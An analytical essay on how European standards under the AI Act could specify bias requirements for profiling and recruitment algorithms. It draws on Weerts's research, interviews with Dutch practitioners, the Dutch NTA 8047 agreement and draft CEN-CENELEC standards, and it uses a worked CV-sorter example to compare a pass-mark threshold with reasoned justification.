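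Decision rules also involve value judgements, because predictions alone don't determine who should get support. Austria's employment service used a model to give less support to jobseekers with the best and the worst prospects, and described the system as objective. Sweden has used similar predictions to give additional support to those with the worst prospects.

The risk also depends on how a developer makes the correction. Training a model on more examples from a minority group may improve its accuracy for that group without harming anyone else, although it can distort the scores if the groups' underlying rates differ. Adding points to every woman's score is much riskier. In *Test-Achats*, the Court refused to let insurers use sex as a proxy for life expectancy or driving behaviour when setting premiums.

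This argument is strongest for inaccurate predictions and invalid targets. Where the data correctly record an unequal society, the paper acknowledges that the line between preventing discrimination and positive action depends on the chosen baseline. It favours a positive duty to prevent discrimination and suggests that the AI Act could be a starting point for one. The Court has not ruled on such algorithmic corrections, and the Breeze ruling came from a national equality body. A software provider that mitigates bias under Article 10 with separate cut-offs for men and women could therefore expose its customers to claims of direct discrimination.

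### What 14 practitioners reported

For the 2026 report, Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector, which here includes organisations with an important social function, such as banks, insurers and health-care providers. Weerts approached them because they worked on the responsible use of algorithms. Five were data analysts or data scientists, seven were internal or external consultants, and two were programme managers. They had between 5 and 25 years' experience in data-related jobs. The semi-structured interviews took place over Microsoft Teams between July and September 2025 and lasted about an hour each. They covered how participants measured differences between groups, decided whether to act, and tried to prevent discrimination.

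All 14 examined whether groups were over- or under-represented among the people selected, and looked at error rates where they could. Error rates were often harder to examine because they require reliable labels. Some participants found random checks difficult to defend to inspectors, who saw little point in visiting people who had almost certainly done nothing wrong. Other checks would need very large samples to find any violations.

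None of the 14 participants reported using debiasing methods, and several were reluctant to use them or opposed to them. They preferred to look for the cause of a difference. Organisations sometimes collected more data, and many dropped protected characteristics and obvious proxies or discussed with subject experts whether each input was relevant. Some participants had little say over the target variable, because their organisation had already chosen it or had nothing better.

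Weighing proportionality was among the hardest tasks. Several participants said that developers should not have to decide this, but felt that organisations sometimes left it to them. Presenting the figures was also difficult. One participant observed that the format can affect how people interpret the data. For instance, the gap between selection rates of 0.25 and 0.30 can be described as 5 percentage points or as 20 per cent. Participants wanted guidance on what a good justification looks like, and examples from other organisations, which mostly discuss such cases in private.

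No practitioner reported difficulty choosing a reference population in the interviews. Given how much courts and their critics disagree about comparisons, this may mean that practitioners use whatever population they have data on, without seeing it as a choice.

Fourteen people in one country cannot show how common any of these practices are. Because Weerts selected people who already worked on responsible use, the sample probably overstates how carefully organisations test their algorithms. It also provides little evidence about commercial providers of recruitment software, who will have to comply with Article 10 and may find an automatic correction more attractive than a long investigation for every customer. Nobody in the study compared debiasing with the alternatives, so its absence does not show that it fails, and the case against it depends on the arguments about causes.

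### Permission to use sensitive data

Many participants could test for differences by sex and age but lacked data on characteristics in the special categories of personal data, such as migration background and sexual orientation. Even an organisation that already held relevant data for another purpose could take years to establish whether it was allowed to use them to test for discrimination.

The exceptions in the EU's general data protection law are awkward to use for discrimination testing. One requires each person's explicit consent. Another covers a substantial public interest but needs a basis in EU or national law, and Weerts found no Dutch law that provided a general basis for such testing. Some organisations had tried postcodes as a stand-in for migration background. Others saw the individual records of Statistics Netherlands as a solution, though these do not cover religion or sexual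 orientation.

When Weerts wrote the report, the AI Act's own exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use such systems, replaced it six months later. In January 2026, while legislators were considering the change, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that processing under the exception remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope, according to the National Law Review. For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a keeps the strict-necessity test and adds its own safeguards to those of data protection law (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*).

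A Dutch agency that uses a high-risk profiling system may therefore now have a legal route that the interviewees lacked in 2025. It still has to obtain the sensitive data and show that other data would not be enough. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis has developed a tool, the Selectiviteitsscan, that lets public bodies test an algorithm through a third party without seeing the sensitive data themselves. An agency that could use this tool may struggle to show that it needs to hold the data.

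## How a standard could specify bias requirements

### What Weerts has said about standards

Weerts does not appear to have commented publicly on the European drafts. The closest comment seems to be a remark about NTA 8047, the Dutch agreement on testing profiling algorithms. In April 2026 Weerts told Cursor that nearly thirty organisations had "jointly written a guideline on how to properly implement fairness methods", which describes the agreement without assessing it. In the 2026 report, Weerts mentions the agreement, then still in preparation, as a recent addition to several Dutch frameworks.

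The 2023 paper on EU non-discrimination law, written when the AI Act was still a proposal, offers some advice to regulators. Weerts and colleagues expected rules on algorithmic bias within a few years and asked what providers would have to do, and when they would have done enough. They advise people to ask why a particular distribution of burdens and benefits is right in its context and who should bear the burden of inequality, instead of asking what value a fairness metric should have. They also warn against picturing the law as a decision tree, with main rules and exceptions, because judges reason about discrimination as a whole and rarely rely on statistics. This advice is awkward for a standards committee because it sets out no procedure, and standards usually look a lot like decision trees.

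Weerts participates in the working group on standardising justice, which plans a joint publication, according to CAIS. The group's research agenda comes from its two leaders, not from Weerts. Xenidis and Fahimi (2025) point out in *Standardising Equality in the Algorithmic Society?* that EU standards used to deal with product safety, and that the AI Act is the first law to rely on them for compliance with fundamental rights. The requirements below are inferences from Weerts's wider work, and Weerts might not endorse all of them.

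### Requirements that the wider work supports

A provider should probably begin by writing down what its system is for and whom it could harm. In an earlier interview, Cursor's *The future of AI*, Weerts said that developers should first check whether a system achieves its intended purpose, and that they quite often skip this step. Some organisations in the 2026 interview study described the harm in simple terms before choosing a metric, using what the Dutch call Jip-and-Janneke language, after two children's book characters. Others used a decision tree that recommends a metric based on a few questions, such as whether an intervention punishes or assists people. Weerts urges caution with such tools, because the organisation still has to justify the choice itself. For a CV sorter, the plain description might be "a woman who could do the job doesn't get an interview". That harm corresponds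 to the false negative rate, which the provider can measure only if it has some way of knowing who could do the job.

The target variable needs its own justification. Weerts told Cursor that an engineer can determine objectively whether a train has broken down, but questioned whether anyone can determine objectively who is a good employee. The 2026 report includes a requirement that a committee could almost copy into a standard. If a target is known to correlate with a protected characteristic, or if this is reasonably plausible, the provider must at least give a substantive justification of the target to show that the algorithm is suitable. Weerts treats validity as a matter of degree and suggests asking whether experts think the variable measures what it should, whether it covers every relevant aspect, whether it agrees with established measures, and whether it correlates with things that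 ought to be irrelevant. A provider can answer each of these questions with evidence. The answers can go out of date, for instance when a change in the law alters who qualifies for a benefit, so some interviewees wanted to store the grounds for each past decision along with the label.

A standard could require providers to give reasons for the outcome, characteristics, reference population and threshold they choose when comparing groups, without making those choices for them. It could be much more specific about statistics. Some interviewees wanted guidance on small datasets and on testing many groups at once. Engineers on a committee are well placed to determine how large a sample must be to detect a given difference, because that is a fairly ordinary technical question.

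If the provider finds a difference, it should establish the cause before correcting it. Some of the interviewees' organisations test whether one input produces most of the difference in scores, or compare versions of the model with and without that input. This helps when a particular input causes the difference. If the difference comes from the target and the provider cannot justify it, the only algorithmic alternative may be a new model with a new target. Because that is expensive, the provider has a motive to prefer another diagnosis, which is a good reason for an outsider to review the evidence.

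According to Cursor, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a team with at least a legal expert, a domain expert and a data scientist. For software that ranks logistics planners, the domain expert should be someone who has hired or managed them. Leiden University's *Experts call for fairer AI recruitment during BIAS Project panel at CPDP* (2026) reports that speakers at a 2026 panel on a standard for fair recruitment wanted more groups to help write the standards, including worker representatives, equality bodies and affected communities.

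Finally, the provider should record its value judgements and monitor the system in use. Some of the people Weerts interviewed wanted organisations to document and explain their choice of metrics, inputs and target. Several wanted better monitoring and complaints procedures. A recruitment software provider cannot monitor its system alone, because only the employer knows who got an interview and how the recruiter used the ranking. A recruiter may also add a bias that the software did not have. The standard would therefore have to specify which information the provider requests from its customers, and what the provider does if they refuse.

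### A pass mark and a reasoned justification

Suppose a provider tests its CV sorter on 500 men and 500 women who applied for jobs as logistics planners. The software selects 200 men and 150 women, so the selection rates are 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. The software was trained on past hires, and its target is whether a person "was hired and stayed two years".

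A standard with a pass mark might require the ratio to be at least 0.80. The provider can meet this requirement in an afternoon by lowering the cut-off for women until the software selects 160 of them. Ten more women get interviews, but nobody has found out why women scored lower, and the provider's customers now apply different cut-offs to men and women, which carries legal risk.

Another standard might instead require the provider to justify its target, explain any difference between groups, and give reasons for any that remains. The provider examines the past hires and finds that many of the women who left within two years did so after their employer refused them part-time hours. Their leaving is weak evidence of whether they could plan deliveries, so the provider retrains the model to predict results on a practical test that employees took after six months. The new version selects 195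 men and 155 women. The provider traces the remaining difference to experience with planning software, records this, and tells employers they will have to show that a particular vacancy requires such experience.

The ratio is now 0.795, so the second version would fail the pass mark, while the first version, with its adjusted cut-off, would pass. These numbers are invented but plausible. A pass mark measures the size of a difference, and the provider's investigation improved the system mostly in other ways.

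The pass mark still has advantages. A small company knows what it has to do, an inspector can check the result quickly, and a provider that would never have looked for a difference has to calculate one. A justification is also easier to fake. The provider could have defended its original target just by saying, truthfully, that staff turnover is expensive.

A committee could combine the two by using a numerical threshold only to trigger an investigation. The provider would have to explain the difference if the ratio fell below the threshold, but a ratio above it would not be enough to clear the system. Weerts would presumably want a threshold that catches small differences, since the 2026 report treats any difference as needing justification. The Dutch agreement works in a broadly similar way.

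### The Dutch agreement and its forerunner

In 2021, Weerts worked on an earlier attempt at practical guidance with Van der Sloot, Keymolen and colleagues. *Non-discriminatie by design*, the research report they wrote with the cooperation of the Institute for Human Rights, includes a section on the need for a new standard. The resulting guideline, which has the same name, is for project leaders who direct system builders, data analysts and AI specialists. It sets out legal, technical and organisational questions for a team to discuss while developing a system. Like Weerts's later work, it does not set a target score.

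NTA 8047 is more formal. The standards institute NEN published it in June 2026, after more than a year of work by technical experts, lawyers and ethicists. *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), by TNO, a Dutch research organisation that helped to write the NTA, reports that 35 organisations took part, including the Tax Administration, the Interior Ministry, universities and civil-society groups. The 65-page NTA covers an algorithm's purpose and context, its data and assumptions, testing and monitoring, and transparency and accountability. For example, a municipality that wants to select people for some form of support would check whether it has defined the purpose clearly and whether its data include variables that correlate with sex or background, and would decide what bias test result it would accept.

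One of the minimum requirements is demographic parity. Cor Veenman, a TNO scientist, explains that if 10 per cent of the population has a migration background, one would expect a similar proportion among the people the algorithm selects. An organisation that finds a significant deviation must justify it or revise its approach.

Veenman's example depends heavily on whether "the population" means the country or the applicants. Suppose a municipality selects benefit applications to check, and people with a migration background make up 25 per cent of applicants but 10 per cent of the country. A selection in which they make up 10 per cent would under-represent them relative to applicants, even though it matches the national figure, and a selection in which they make up 25 per cent would look suspicious only when compared with that figure. Weerts's requirement to justify the reference population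 would catch the wrong comparison, while an instruction only to calculate demographic parity might not.

TNO stresses that following the agreement does not guarantee non-discrimination; in Veenman's words, it "does not act as a referee". Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026) adds that the agreement describes a method for investigating indirect discrimination, and that the Interior Ministry wants to run pilots to see how it works in practice. There is little evidence yet that the agreement changes what organisations do. Two Dutch members of parliament, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, want to go further than voluntary guidance. Their *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen* proposes a law requiring both qualitative and quantitative testing of the government's risk-profiling algorithms.

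NTA 8047 is an imperfect model for a European standard. Its working group wrote it for algorithms that do not count as AI systems under the Act, such as rules for selecting files. Its users are government bodies that develop or use the algorithm themselves, so they can generally find out why the algorithm exists and what happens to the people it selects. A company that sells one CV sorter to hundreds of employers knows much less. It could still follow the same steps, but it would have to leave some of the answers to its customers, and a European standard would need to specify which ones.

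### The European drafts on bias and datasets

JTC 21 is working on two draft European standards, marked "prEN", that directly concern the bias duties in Article 10. One, prEN 18283, covers managing bias, and the other, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed both as under development in July 2026, and neither was finished by late October. The sheet also lists ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 international technical specification on unwanted bias in classification and regression, which the European committee can draw on.

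According to the public scope statement in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the draft standard defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias from the algorithm, including design choices. This fits Weerts's account fairly well, because a simple model can work well for the majority and badly for a minority even when the data are sound.

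More worryingly, the scope also includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", where a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. Whether a bias counts as unwanted would depend partly on what these companies wrote down. A provider whose specification mentions only sex might disregard a disadvantage for older applicants, although Article 10 refers to discrimination that EU law prohibits, whatever the provider specifies. The full text may well cover such cases, since the statement uses the word "includes" and places the scope "in the context of the AI Act". If Weerts is right that the important choices come before the measurement, the standard should require providers to justify the specification itself.

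Dividing the work between two documents could also make it unclear which one covers the target variable. The target variable is a column in a dataset, so the dataset standard might cover it, but choosing it is a design decision, so the bias standard might too. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a JTC 21 technical report that may help, as it will explain how the standards relate to one another.

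People outside the committee can object to a draft during its public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that any stakeholder in a member country can then comment, even without belonging to the national standards body. But the calendar JTC 21 presented in late 2025 strictly limits the time for resolving comments. There may be enough time to correct a definition, but probably not to settle who should bear the burden of a difference between groups.

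### Whether an auditor can check a reason

Willy Tadema, a Dutch government adviser and member of JTC 21, makes the usual case for firm criteria in *AI en standaarden* (2024), which describes harmonised standards as technical specifications that are measurable and testable, and therefore enforceable. A requirement to "choose an appropriate target" doesn't meet this description, because two auditors could read the same file and disagree, and a provider could not know in advance which auditor's reading would apply.

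An auditor can still check much of a justification. They can rerun the provider's calculations, confirm that it chose its metric before seeing the results, count the alternatives it tested, and ask whether anyone outside the development team reviewed the conclusion. In the recruitment example, the auditor could ask for evidence that staying two years is related to performance. Deciding whether that evidence is good enough takes judgement, but accountants exercise similar judgement when they assess a company's estimate of its property's value. The standard would have to define adequate evidence. If it required only that reasons exist, a provider with bad reasons could still obtain the presumption of conformity.

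Process rules can also turn into box-ticking, as Weerts's own interviews suggest. Some participants reported that existing frameworks contain questions that do not seem relevant to every case, and that completing one data protection assessment can take years. Staff then lose interest and treat the framework as a checklist, although many interviewees thought the discussion about justification was the essential part. TNO itself recommends working through NTA 8047 "broadly as a checklist". A pass mark has the same problem, because it gives staff a single item to tick. A shorter set of questions might help, with more added for systems that show a difference. The process would still take a lot of work, and Weerts acknowledged to Cursor that involving all the necessary experts can make one doubt whether an algorithm is the most efficient way of working.

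In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) warn that standards could be either too vague or too prescriptive. They call bias a highly contested concept, "even (or perhaps especially) in technical fields", which makes it hard to agree on how to treat it. A committee under pressure to agree may well settle on wording that everyone can interpret in their own way.

The committee can be more prescriptive about some things than others. Besides statistical methods, it could set rules on a few points where the law is fairly clear. Weerts and colleagues cite *Milkova*, in which the Court of Justice indicated that redressing discrimination means giving the disadvantaged group the same advantages as the favoured one, as long as no other measures have restored equal treatment. In *Cresco*, a case about religious holidays, an employer could not restore equality by taking a benefit away from the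 workers who had it. A standard could reasonably forbid providers from equalising error rates solely by making a system worse for the group it serves best. It would need an exception or a different rule for cases such as a fixed number of interviews, where one applicant's gain is another's loss. The choice of target and reference population is much harder to fix in advance, so the standard should require providers to give reasons for their choice.

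### Who should settle questions of rights

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) objects to having standards bodies define bias and fairness at all. The campaign group argues that these definitions are political, that experts from technology companies dominate the standards bodies, and that independent experts and civil society have little or no say. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, explains how this conflicts with the EU's own system, which was meant to keep political decisions within the EU institutions and leave only "purely technical" ones to the standards bodies. A committee that decides how much worse women may fare than men is making a political decision, even if it expresses the limit as a precise number.

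The European Commission's case for standards is mainly practical. Its *General FAQ* says that they translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. Without a standard, each provider would have to devise its own way to demonstrate compliance, and assessors would have little to compare it with. This is a strong argument for common definitions, tests and records, but a weaker one for a common threshold, because the legal requirement contains no threshold to translate.

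The standards bodies have also tried to widen participation. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) describes a JTC 21 task group that planned public webinars and indicators to help working groups measure how inclusive they are. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has since signed a memorandum with CEN and CENELEC to contribute research and expertise to JTC 21. Equality experts can point out where a draft misreads the law, but their participation doesn't give a private body the authority to decide questions the law leaves open.

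The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that the Commission could use its power to write common specifications to cover fundamental rights concerns that the standards miss. It also proposes a benchmarking institute to address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately, and to supplement the committee's procedural standards with more substantive ones. These proposals also challenge Weerts's approach, because a standard made up of questions and records could let everyone postpone the hard decisions. Public institutions would have more authority to make those decisions, but would find it just as hard to set a single threshold.

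Asking for reasons does not make the committee neutral either. The committee still decides which reasons a provider must give, and the provider, another private company, supplies the first answers. But a regulator, an equality body or a rejected applicant's lawyer can dispute a written reason on its merits. If the standard sets a number and the provider meets it, there may be no written reason to dispute.
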